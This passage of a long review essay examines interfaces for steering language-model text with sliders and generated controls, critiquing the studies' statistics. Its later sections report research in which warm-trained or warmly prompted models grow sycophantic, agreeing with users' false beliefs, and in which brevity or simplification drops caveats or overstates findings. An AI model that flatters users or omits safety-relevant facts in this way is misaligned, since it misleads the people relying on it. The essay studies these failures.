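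Novelty may have raised the ratings too. The closest test of this is the PromptCanvas field study, in which ten of the 18 lab participants used an improved version in their own work for two weeks. They rated its creativity support 80 out of 100, close to the full group's 82 in the lab, so ratings stayed high at least among people willing to come back. But they didn't rate a chat interface again, so the study can't show whether the advantage over chat lasted.

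Finally, participants may have wanted to please the researchers, since it was easy to guess which interface was their invention. Politeness alone would tend to raise all of that interface's ratings by similar amounts, but the gaps between the two interfaces varied. Among the nine average ratings Zhang and colleagues report for each interface, the gap was 1.25 points for conveying what one wanted, 2.17 for felt control and 3.50 for comparing versions. The largest gap appeared where the chat interface most clearly lacked a feature, since Malleable Prompting displays earlier versions as a branching diagram. Politeness could still have added something to every rating.

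Most plausibly, the controls gave people somewhat better control over the degree of a change, and their ratings also reflect an easier process and a better display of earlier versions. The study can't establish how much each of these contributed to the 2.17-point rise, so the whole rise can't be credited to the sliders. The smaller rise in the outcome score doesn't show that it was an illusion, either.

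### What a chat window leaves out

Researchers often compare their tools with chat because most people use chat. Their tools differed from the chat window in much more than the controls, so the comparison is less fair than it seems when the same model writes the text in both.

| Study | Comparison | Advantages only the new tool had |
|---|---|---|
| Textoshop | Text editor with ChatGPT copy, plus any other software | A resizing method that chooses among many versions |
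| Malleable Prompting | Chat on the same small model | Prompt suggestions from GPT-5.3, a diagram of versions, attribution highlights |
| PromptCanvas, first lab study | Chat on the same model | Suggested cards and values, an editor for the draft |
| PromptCanvas, second lab study | Wordcraft, a story-writing tool | Replies in about half the time |

The prompt suggestions in Malleable Prompting matter most for the outcome score. When the user clicks a button, GPT-5.3 adds up to three preferences that the user hasn't stated, such as a tone or an audience. Participants used this step for 22 of the 24 first prompts they sent to the system, and kept 93% of the resulting words. Chat users had to write everything themselves. The suggestions may not have matched the target, but they gave people more to adjust, and they came from a much larger model than the one writing the text. Some of the 11 extra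 properties may therefore be due to GPT-5.3.

In the second PromptCanvas lab study, Amin and colleagues had 18 new participants write one short story with PromptCanvas and one with Wordcraft, which lets writers highlight a passage and ask for a rewrite, or have the model continue the story. Participants rated their control over the result at 5.94 out of 7 with PromptCanvas and 4.28 with Wordcraft, a significant difference (p = .016) equal to 28% of the scale. The advantage in felt control therefore doesn't depend on comparing PromptCanvas with a bare chat window.

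This comparison is also flawed, because the tools differed in speed. Wordcraft took 8.7 seconds to respond on average and PromptCanvas took 4.5, and a longer wait could easily make a tool feel less controllable, whatever its design. Two-thirds of participants said Wordcraft made them feel more rushed than PromptCanvas did. A writer can also have good control over a story's general direction but poor control over its individual sentences, and some participants saw an advantage in Wordcraft that the average rating doesn't show. One liked that only the highlighted sentence changed, while another found it hard to tell which parts of the text PromptCanvas had altered.

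Amin and colleagues also asked about authorship, and ratings averaged 4.22 for PromptCanvas and 3.67 for Wordcraft, not a significant difference. Most participants had begun by asking the model for a complete draft. Choosing its tone or plot afterward may have made them feel that they were directing the story, but not that they had written it.

A fairer comparison for sliders would give both groups the same strong model, text editor, version history and prompt suggestions, and vary only the control. It would also include preset buttons. Gmail users already have buttons, typed instructions and Undo, so the useful question is whether a seven-position slider would add anything. None of these studies compared a slider with those controls, and neither did Mallavarapu and Gu when they tested DimSteer with 16 people.

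### How many sliders people can handle

The most detailed evidence on the drawbacks of adding more sliders comes from images. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to turn one computer-generated face into another by moving sliders. Everyone did the task with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with ordinary sliders and once with sliders that had five small previews of the face at different positions.

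Each added slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19%, so going from one slider to five roughly doubled it. Each one also added about 23 seconds to the task. With more sliders, people's final faces were further from the target, and they found the work more demanding and frustrating. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

Part of the added work was unavoidable because each new slider had its own target position, so a ten-slider task required up to ten corrections, compared with one for a single slider. Participants also did the tasks in order from fewest sliders to most. Dang and colleagues chose this order so that practice would help with the hardest tasks, but participants may also have been tired by then.

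The previews reduced the number of actions by about 17% and made people less likely to move a slider past its target. With ordinary sliders, people's first moves typically took the face further from the target, as they tried each slider to find out what it did. This did not happen with previews. But people were not significantly faster or more accurate with previews, nor did they find the task significantly less demanding. They may have spent the time they saved looking at the previews.

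The sliders had no labels, and labels were the improvement participants requested most. A slider marked Formality should be easier to use than one that changes a face in some unnamed way, so a limit of three to five may be too strict for text. Still, PromptCanvas users stayed close to that limit without being told to. They created 10 to 12 cards per task in the lab but had only three or four active, on average, when they asked for a rewrite. When Amin and colleagues tried 50 to 150 cards at once, the software stayed responsive but the text got worse, especially for short drafts, because too many instructions competed.

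Previews would also be harder to provide for text, because a person can compare five small faces at a glance but has to read five versions of an email. Four sliders would require 20 emails, and moving any slider could change all of them. A designer could instead preview a single sentence at each end of the scale. The office manager could then see how stiff the highest setting is without generating the whole email, though she couldn't tell from the preview that the email would leave out the Friday deadline.

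## Controls that the system proposes or sets

Users may sense that a draft is wrong without knowing how to fix it. Software can help by choosing which controls to show, setting their starting positions, or adjusting them during the conversation. This saves users work but also takes decisions away from them.

A language model can vary its text in far more ways than a screen can show, so any interface has to narrow the choice. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes a tool for strengthening or weakening concepts inside a model, and notes that earlier tools of this kind overwhelmed people with options. Three prototypes narrow the choice in different ways, and researchers have tested each with 14 to 16 people.

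### Options written for each request

In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied people who use a chatbot to understand something, such as a spreadsheet formula. They first surveyed 38 employees of a large software company. The employees wanted the AI to respond predictably, which favors a fixed set of controls, but they also wanted controls suited to each task.

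The researchers therefore built two versions of a chatbot. One always shows the same six controls, including ones for the user's expertise and the explanation's length and tone. In the other, a language model generates new controls for each question. For a question about a spreadsheet formula, these might include a list of learning objectives with "Troubleshooting" as one choice. Users of this version can also request other controls by typing. Both versions add the selected options to the prompt and rewrite the answer after every change.

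Sixteen people used both versions, doing three tasks in each with up to seven minutes per task. On average, they rated the generated controls 6.44 out of 7 for effectiveness in controlling the AI's output, and the fixed controls 5.81 (p = .0245). The published averages, medians and test statistic imply that all 16 gave the generated controls a 6 or 7, and that 11 gave the fixed controls a 6 or 7 too. The gap was wider when people rated their need for more control, which averaged 2.75 with the generated controls and 4.44 with the fixed ones (p = .0174).

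The p-values are less reliable than they look. Drosos and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups, but the same 16 people rated both versions. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the mistake probably didn't create these two results. A paired test might give stronger or weaker results, depending on the individual ratings. Participants also answered 11 such questions after each version, and neither p-value is below .0045, the threshold under the simplest correction for 11 tests.

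It is also unclear what people liked about the generated version. Unlike the fixed version, it let them ask for a control they wanted, so they may have valued that more than the software's own suggestions.

The study had no plain-chat condition either. Drosos and colleagues left it out because nearly 90% of the survey respondents had said flexible control was important to them. But those answers don't show that menus provide control better than typing. Amin and colleagues compared chat with a tool that suggests controls, and most participants preferred the tool, though it differed from chat in other ways too.

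People said the fixed options helped them more when the task was to explain a short piece of Python code (p = .0355). Each person did this task only once, so this comparison was between two groups of eight, and the test was appropriate. But this was the only significant result among 12 comparisons (two ratings on each of six tasks), so it may be due to chance. Still, options for expertise level and step-by-step format could plausibly be what a beginner needs when reading code.

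### Not knowing what an option will do

One of the most common complaints in interviews was that people couldn't predict how the AI would apply an option. Changing the expertise level altered the number of examples, and changing the length altered which systems the AI recommended. One participant saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until choosing a longer response, and concluded that "some options nullify other options that you put in".

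Some of these complaints concerned the fixed controls, so generated options aren't the only source of the problem. But people can learn how a fixed control behaves because they see it every time, while a generated option may appear for one question and never again. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls*, which announced an open-source version of the tool, reports that some participants found the generated controls opaque because they saw the effect only once the new answer appeared.

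The ratings don't show how common this was. For the statement "I understood what each control would do to the explanation", the published averages are 6.44 for generated controls and 5.31 for fixed ones. That gap is larger than the one for effectiveness, yet the test found no significant difference (p = .519). The 6.44 is probably a misprint, because an average of 6.44 can't produce the reported test statistic.

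Several participants dealt with the uncertainty by clicking through the options and comparing the answers. Another noticed short paragraphs at the end of answers that explained what the AI had done, and assumed, perhaps naively, that the options had worked as described. The researchers had instructed the model to mention any option it used. Such a note indicates that the model took the option into account, but it doesn't show that the text changed as intended or that nothing else changed.

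One participant asked for sliders, such as one for the number of examples, but five thought finer settings would be harder to tell apart than a few separate choices. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing Gmail's buttons with a seven-position slider, at least where users can't see what each position does.

The software also selects an initial value for every generated option, so it shapes the first answer before the user changes anything. The instructions for the model that writes the options include an example in which a user asks for explanations that match her expertise in data analysis. The sample response preselects "Novice", although she hasn't said how much she knows. An ordinary chatbot also has to guess the user's level, but it doesn't display the guess, whereas here she can correct it if she notices it.

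### Less effort without clearly more control

Mallavarapu and Gu tested DimSteer with 16 people who had experience of prompting. DimSteer's sliders come from differences among the model's own drafts. Each person revised five drafts twice, once by typing instructions and once with sliders, and half started with each method. Four tasks, including the night-market description and the crashed-system message, were the same for everyone, and each participant brought the fifth.

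The researchers told people not to type instructions for revising the text while using the sliders, although the full version of DimSteer allows it. The study therefore compared sliders alone with prompting alone. People could still add their own sliders, and five did.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
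| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Own success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control with it | 7 | 9 |
| People who would rather use it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The drop in effort is large and consistent. All 16 people rated mental demand and frustration lower with the sliders, and all 16 finished faster on average. The median was 4.5 slider changes per task against 3.5 prompts, so the time saved didn't come from making fewer changes. Dividing the median times by these figures gives about 43 seconds per slider change and 98 seconds per prompt, even though DimSteer took about 15 seconds to produce each new draft. Most of the saving must have come from people spending less time thinking, typing and reading.

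Some of the difference in time may have come from the restricted options. A person with three sliders has less to decide than a person with an empty text box, and runs out of things to try sooner. The times were also surprisingly uniform for tasks that people could end whenever they were satisfied, at 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompting, so the way the researchers ran the sessions may also have affected them.

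The results on control are much less clear. The 16 people split 9 to 7 in favor of sliders, which is compatible with anything from about 30% to 80% of similar users feeling more in control with them. Any advantage was too small for this study to detect, but that doesn't show the two methods are equal.

Sliders can be easy to use and still give the user little control over anything but the qualities they adjust. Suppose the tool offers the office manager writing the boiler email sliders for Urgency, Formality and Directness. She can try several versions in a few minutes without having to word a request. But if the new draft leaves out Friday, none of the sliders will reliably put it back. Participants who preferred prompting gave this kind of reason. One wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want."

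The ban on typing made this problem worse than it would be in a real product, and several participants asked for both methods together. The ban also makes the results harder to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants felt far more in control with sliders than with chat. Those sliders came from phrases in the user's own prompt, and people could still edit the prompt. Either difference could explain why participants' sense of control rose more clearly in that study than with DimSteer.

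In the study of generated options, by contrast, participants who compared the two versions directly found the generated controls slightly more demanding than the fixed ones, but they still preferred them and felt less need for further control. Because more options can add work as well as control, a designer who measures only effort would tend to favor short lists of ready-made sliders, even if people then couldn't make the changes they cared about.

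DimSteer's sliders also changed more than their names suggested. Participants mostly agreed that the labels described the changes accurately (median 5 out of 7), but were lukewarm on whether the sliders changed only what the labels described (median 4.5, range 3 to 7). They evidently wanted to see what had changed. Thirteen of the 16 participants opened the diff view while using sliders, compared with 11 while prompting, and nine kept it open throughout their slider tasks, compared with six throughout their prompting tasks. But the logs show only that the diff view was open, and no one tested whether people noticed unwanted changes.

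### When the software moves the slider

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo and colleagues also let the software choose the setting. They gave 14 people four chatbots for planning tasks such as choosing a gift or a restaurant. For each task, they measured one preference, such as where the user stood between budget and luxury. One chatbot had a slider for this preference, which the user could move at any time.

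The second chatbot set the slider through a calibration before the conversation. It showed the user two replies written with different settings and asked which she preferred. If she slightly preferred the second, the chatbot moved the first reply's setting halfway toward the second's and showed a new pair. After two or three rounds, when the replies seemed about equal, it fixed the setting for the conversation.

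The third version adjusted its settings during the conversation. If the user rejected a suggestion as too expensive, the software moved the setting toward budget and displayed the result, for example as "40% budget". The fourth version, used for comparison, was an ordinary chatbot that people could steer only by prompting.

Before the tasks, participants had rated each preference from 1 to 10. The researchers then scored the chatbots' replies against Yelp reviews, as in their tests of the method. They calculated the correlation between these scores and the participants' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

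| Chatbot | Reply and stated preference | Reply and slider setting | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-set slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 people |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 people |
| Automatic learning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 people |
| Prompting only | 0.11 | no setting | no one |

The slider and calibration chatbots matched stated preferences better than prompting did, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values (p < .001 for both) suggest. With 14 independent people, the slider's correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about .10, so the researchers must have counted individual replies. Replies to one person aren't independent, because they share the same preference, task and slider. With only the 14 people counted, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.09 to 0.80 for the slider and −0.45 to 0.60 for prompting, which overlap heavily.

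The slider also had a built-in advantage on this measure. Its ends were labeled "Budget" and "Luxury", which prompted people to express the preference the researchers would score. Someone using the plain chatbot might have cared more about finding a gift her mother would use and never mentioned price. The chatbot's replies could then score poorly on cost but still suit her.

Calibration produced the replies that best matched people's stated preferences, but those replies had almost no relationship to the settings it produced. One participant's calibration ended at 75% budget, although this person wanted something more expensive and kept typing requests such as "how about reputable or designer options". People who corrected a wrong setting this way would get replies that matched their preferences but not the slider. The good match is therefore poor evidence that the calibration worked. It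 may show that people can override a bad setting by prompting, at least on the model the researchers had picked because it responded well to typed preferences.

Ratings of perceived control, satisfaction and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ significantly between prompting and any of the three new chatbots. With 14 participants, the study could have detected only large differences. The interviews suggest another reason, that people wanted different amounts of control. Some liked moving the slider themselves, while others preferred to talk and let the software infer the setting. One participant found the displayed percentage helpful, but another said "it felt judgy". People in both groups wanted to be able to correct a wrong guess.

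Bo and colleagues then compared prompting with each person's favorite of the three new chatbots, meaning the one that person rated themselves most likely to use. Favorites scored significantly higher on satisfaction and on whether people expected the chatbot to remember their preferences, and the difference in perceived control narrowly missed significance. This analysis is partly circular. If ratings were pure chance with no ties, the best of three new chatbots would beat prompting for three people in four, but the statistical test assumes one in two. Choosing the favorite by one question and comparing it on another reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a person who rates a chatbot highly on one question tends to do so on others.

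Stronger evidence is that none of the 14 people had plain prompting as their favorite. If people had no real preference among the four chatbots, the chance of this would be about 2%. But the paper's figures cast some doubt on this result. The test result for likelihood of use seems to imply that three people rated their favorite lower than the chatbot it was compared with, which the definition of a favorite rules out.

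Matching a stated preference may also be the wrong goal, because a reply can score close to that preference without being the one the user would choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy in AI responses, then rated responses from several models. People who gave a quality high priority did not give higher ratings to responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, but they did favor models that other people perceived as strong on that quality. Concrete requests better predicted ratings, since people who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length. Price is more concrete than creativity, so the ratings in *Steerable Chatbots* may be a better guide than these findings suggest.

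### Does a slider reveal a preference or create one?

All 16 participants in the DimSteer study agreed that the sliders offered qualities they wanted to adjust. But 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, and the other was neutral.

Mallavarapu and Gu see this as recognition, in which the writer already has a preference she can't name and finds the word for it on the slider. But the slider may instead create the preference. Suppose a Warmth slider appears beside the boiler email, and the office manager moves it up and likes the result. She may have felt all along that the draft was cold, or she may have started to care about warmth only because the slider made it seem like something an email should have. In the second case, a Confidence slider might have pleased her just as much.

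In some cases, participants clearly recognized a slider as something they already wanted, because they had written down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders. One wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and, on seeing Formality, said that was what they had meant. Other cases are less clear. A participant who wanted a storm description to feel more intense and uncomfortable welcomed a slider called Dissonance, saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". This participant already wanted discomfort, but may have got the specific idea of dissonance from the slider.

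The figure of 15 out of 16 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from one question, asked after people had used the sliders, about what they would otherwise have done. In a smaller test, eight other people saw only the slider names and said they would have thought to request 52% of DimSteer's and 68% of those proposed by an ordinary chatbot. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, most of the discovered directions matched something people had requested without seeing any suggestions. People therefore do think of many of these qualities, though not every person thinks of all of them.

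Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that people often have to form preferences before anyone can ask about them. A first-time hiker can't say how deep the treads on her boots should be until someone explains that the depth affects which ground she can walk on safely. In their study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as price and neckline. When they were unsure, they could ask for examples or an explanation. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

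This shows that examples help people give an answer, but it doesn't show where the answer comes from, because the study counted any written preference, whether it was a firm opinion or a guess made to satisfy the question. The paper also describes a simulated shopper for testing AI assistants, whose target item is fixed from the start. The assistant can make the shopper aware of more preferences but can't change them, so the simulation only allows for revealing preferences, although Saracay and colleagues write about constructing them.

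Creating a preference isn't necessarily bad. The hiker who learns about treads has a new preference and a good reason for it. A Warmth slider gives the office manager no such reason, because it doesn't show her whether landlords answer warm emails faster. If sliders do create preferences, whoever chooses which sliders to include influences what users want, even when users set every slider themselves. Drosos and colleagues told their model that, for open-ended requests, it might include options the user would not think of controlling. Under the first reading this helps the user, while under the second it also influences what the user wants.

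Researchers could tell the two readings apart by measuring what people choose when no slider is in view.

| Test | If the slider reveals a preference | If the slider creates one |
|---|---|---|
| Before any slider appears, people choose between unlabeled drafts | They already favor drafts with more of the quality | They show no consistent choice |
| Different people get different sliders at random | They use the sliders that fit their earlier choices and ignore the rest | They want whichever qualities they were offered |
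| A week later, people choose between unlabeled drafts again | Those who saw the slider choose like those who didn't | Those who saw it now favor the quality more |

The third test needs a comparison group that uses the same chatbot without the slider, because people change with practice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days, some with personalized models and some without. Several changes came mainly from repeated use. Without the non-personalized group, the researchers might have attributed those changes to personalization.

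Each person would also have to make many choices. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate reliably how much weight an individual gave to features such as length. Comparing group averages would require fewer choices from each person, but it couldn't show which people already had a preference and which formed it by using the slider.

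## When a style setting also changes the substance

Most text controls have labels that describe a style, such as shorter, simpler or warmer. But a language model produces style and content together, so a style setting can also change the content. DimSteer's users were lukewarm on whether its sliders changed only what the labels described, and the more playful explanations printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper no longer included a warning about incorrect information. Other researchers have tested models on questions with known answers, where they can check whether a change of style also makes the text less accurate.

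### Omissions the user asked for

In an invented example, a man with a sore back asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. It replies: "Yes, ibuprofen often helps with back pain. Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with food. Don't combine it with a blood thinner such as warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding. If you have ever had a stomach ulcer, ask a pharmacist first. Try to keep moving, since bed rest tends to slow recovery."

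He finds this too long and moves the length slider from 4 to 2. The new answer reads, "Yes, ibuprofen often helps with back pain. Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with food." If he checks each sentence, he will find nothing wrong. But the two-sentence caveat is gone, and if he takes warfarin, he needed it more than anything else in the original answer.

A shorter text must omit something, so the user asked for an omission when he moved the slider, and the slider hasn't simply malfunctioned. He would probably be happy to lose the advice about bed rest. A change of content is requested if the user would recognize it as part of what he chose, and unannounced if the label gave him no reason to expect it. By choosing "shorter", he asked for less detail but didn't specify which details should go. The model has to choose, and it may not have been told that he takes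 warfarin. For someone who takes no other medicine and has never had an ulcer, the short answer may be better.

The model could have kept the caveat and still given a short answer, because "Not with blood thinners or after a stomach ulcer" would have added only nine words. A user can reasonably expect a shorter answer to keep whatever might change his decision, even if it leaves out the explanation.

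False statements are a clearer case of a style setting changing the substance, because nobody requests them by choosing a style. They are also easier to score than omissions, so most of the experiments on length and warmth count errors and provide little evidence about lost caveats.

### Shorter answers

Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI products, found that many models became worse at rejecting false premises when told to be brief. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reported drops of up to 20%. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but it has published its test code and a public set of questions, so others can repeat the work.

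In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned material from satirical websites and joking forum posts into serious-sounding questions. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. A model passes if it answers that it knows of no such plan, and fails if it presents the made-up story as fact, as one did by describing a confidential agreement between France and Italy. Each of 17 models gave about 876 answers in English, French or Spanish, roughly half under a neutral instruction and half under an instruction to answer briefly or "in a few words". Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged all the answers, including their own, by majority vote.

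Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse under the short instructions. *That is all*, a repost of a press article, gives figures for two of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. If each score is based on about 440 answers, as in the paper, the margin of error on Gemini's 20-point fall is about 6 points either way, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear difference, though a test of this size could miss a fall of a few points.

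Dora's explanation is that an effective rebuttal takes more space than a wrong answer. That may be true of some questions, but a rebuttal can be as short as "I know of no such plan." Another possibility is that the model interprets a request for a few words as a request for a name rather than an argument about the question. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. If space is the problem, a length slider needs a higher minimum, but if the model misinterprets the request, adding an instruction to point out false premises might be enough.

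These figures probably overstate the danger for everyday questions, since Giskard designed its questions to mislead. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Today's chatbots may do much better or fail in other ways.

Giskard's test is closer to a standing preference for concise answers than to a Shorten button. With a standing preference, the model writes a short answer from the start, leaving the user without a longer version to compare it with. A Shorten button starts from an existing draft, so the more likely danger is that it drops a caveat, and the user can compare the two versions.

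### Simpler explanations

People who ask for simpler text often want its content to change too. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people, most from universities and scientific fields, explore unfamiliar topics with an ordinary chatbot and with one that had a five-step complexity slider. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility. When lowering the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text.

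Models followed that request inconsistently. Panigrahi and August gave five model configurations 98 scientific questions with expert-written answers, and asked for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and had GPT-4.1 count the separate facts. The table shows the share of questions for which each measure rose at every step up in complexity.

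| Model | Jargon | Number of facts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% |

This standard is strict because one wrong step out of four counts as a failure. Five versions in random order would meet it less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.1's score of 51% for facts with a wider range of audiences is therefore far above chance, though Panigrahi and August wrongly call it close to chance. On single steps, the number of facts moved in the right direction in 57% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the step.

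Some of the failures would still confuse a user. From level 4 to level 5, GPT-5.1 increased the jargon for only 28% of questions, so someone who moved the slider down from 5 to 4 to get plainer language would usually get more jargon. Length is also a poor guide to how much information was lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers became shorter at every step down for all 98 questions, but they lost facts at every step for only 43%. The fact count also doesn't show which facts were lost or whether the remaining text was correct.

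Simplifying a text can change its meaning by removing details that limit a claim. If a study found that a drug reduced pain in 60 women over eight weeks, "the drug reduces pain" claims much more than the study found. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to look for such overstatement. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but the study included none released after early 2025.

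Those percentages are for summaries in general, so they don't measure how much a simplicity slider would add to the overstatement. They do show that asking for accuracy doesn't reliably fix it. A reader who wanted a simple summary is unlikely to notice the overstatement, because nothing in the text indicates that limits were left out.

### A slider for personal relevance

People may also choose a setting for an effect that its label doesn't describe. *Steering AI-Driven Personalization of Scientific Text for General Audiences* (Kim, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents TranSlider, which uses GPT-4o to explain scientific articles through analogies from the reader's life. The reader fills in a profile with hobbies, location and favorite food, then sets the degree of personalization from 0 to 100. Fifteen people without research backgrounds used it on two articles, one about health and one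 about the environment, and generated 268 explanations.

Higher personalization settings produced somewhat longer texts (r = 0.36, or about 13% of the variation in length), and some readers felt that lower settings left out scientific concepts and findings. Neither length nor scientific depth is part of what "personalization" means, but several people preferred low settings because the texts were shorter. One said, "I want it to be personalized, but I don't want it lengthy." Such a reader has to give up one preference to get the other. Separate sliders for length and personalization would help if each had little effect on the other.

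The evidence on TranSlider's accuracy is limited. Before the main study, three scientists read explanations of their own papers and found no errors. Kim and colleagues then changed the prompt to add a second paragraph about what the research means for the reader, so the scientists' check didn't cover the version that participants used. The new paragraph was also riskier, because it applied findings to details that the original article didn't mention. One participant had listed Korean barbecue and beef noodle soup as favorite foods, and the explanation of the health article warned that both are high in sugar.

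On the other hand, moving the slider sometimes helped readers notice a misunderstanding. One participant had thought BRCA2, a gene linked to breast cancer, was a sugar, and noticed the mistake after reading other versions. But the researchers had asked everyone to view at least five settings per article, and some participants said they wouldn't normally read several versions. Another participant said of the text, "I might not trust it because it keeps changing."

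### Models trained to be warm

The evidence of errors is strongest for warmth, but most of it concerns models that researchers had retrained. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

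The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, from 4.9 percentage points higher on trivia to 8.6 higher on medicine. The gap widened when the researchers added a sentence to the question expressing sadness or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
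|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from separate statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions. If a model gets 20% of plain questions wrong, the average effect would raise its error rate to about 27%.

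An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes sample answers that show why such errors are easy to miss. One question asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat. The warm Llama-70B generated an answer that expressed gladness that the user had asked, stated that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients", and recommended checking the labels. The answer is kind and sounds sensible, so a user who checks only for warmth would be satisfied with it.

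Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so retraining alone wasn't the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one test. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

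Brevity doesn't always make a model less accurate, at least when training has taught it to be brief while keeping the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their cold models on replies that were concise as well as unemotional, and the models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Giskard, by contrast, only instructed its models to be brief, and it tested them with questions designed to mislead.

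The cause of the warmth effect is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn warmth and agreement from the same texts. Human raters may also have rewarded friendly answers over correct ones during earlier training. Either would explain why a model can retain its knowledge but answer less reliably in a warm conversation.

### Choosing a warm setting

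Selecting More for warmth in ChatGPT is closer to giving the model a written instruction than to retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such instructions on the original versions of Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Prompting alone also lowered accuracy, but by less than training did, and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when users had stated a false belief. These are the worst cases, so a typical user should see a smaller effect.

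The instruction was also stronger than what many people would have in mind when they choose a warmer tone. The model was to behave like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance and validate feelings. Validation is close to agreement, so part of the effect may come from that request and not from friendly wording. The prompt ended with an instruction to change only the communication style, but this did not prevent the errors. None of these experiments used ChatGPT's warmth menu, and a company can train its models to handle such a setting better than they handle a general instruction.

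*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. It tests prompts with four increasing levels of empathy, which makes its design closer to a slider. It compares these with a prompt for warmth in every answer and with three prompts that apply warmth more carefully, for instance by putting correctness first. The prompt tests use GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small, old models, so the results are a limited guide to current chatbots.

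*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were rarely cold but often sycophantic, meaning that they sided with the user when they shouldn't have. A prompt to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them fail more often at what the paper calls calibrated validation, which is roughly giving the acknowledgment that a person's situation warrants. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

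*FIGS* didn't test a warm setting, so it can't show whether warmth still reduces accuracy in these models. It does show that an accuracy setting can also reduce support, so a user who asks only for facts may get less than she wanted. A single slider from cold to warm is therefore a poor design, because it makes users trade warmth against accuracy. One of the prompts in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* tells the model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. If a model can follow that instruction reliably, the man with the sore back could turn warmth all the way up and get sympathy for his back along with a blunt warning about warfarin.

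## Whether users see and check what changed

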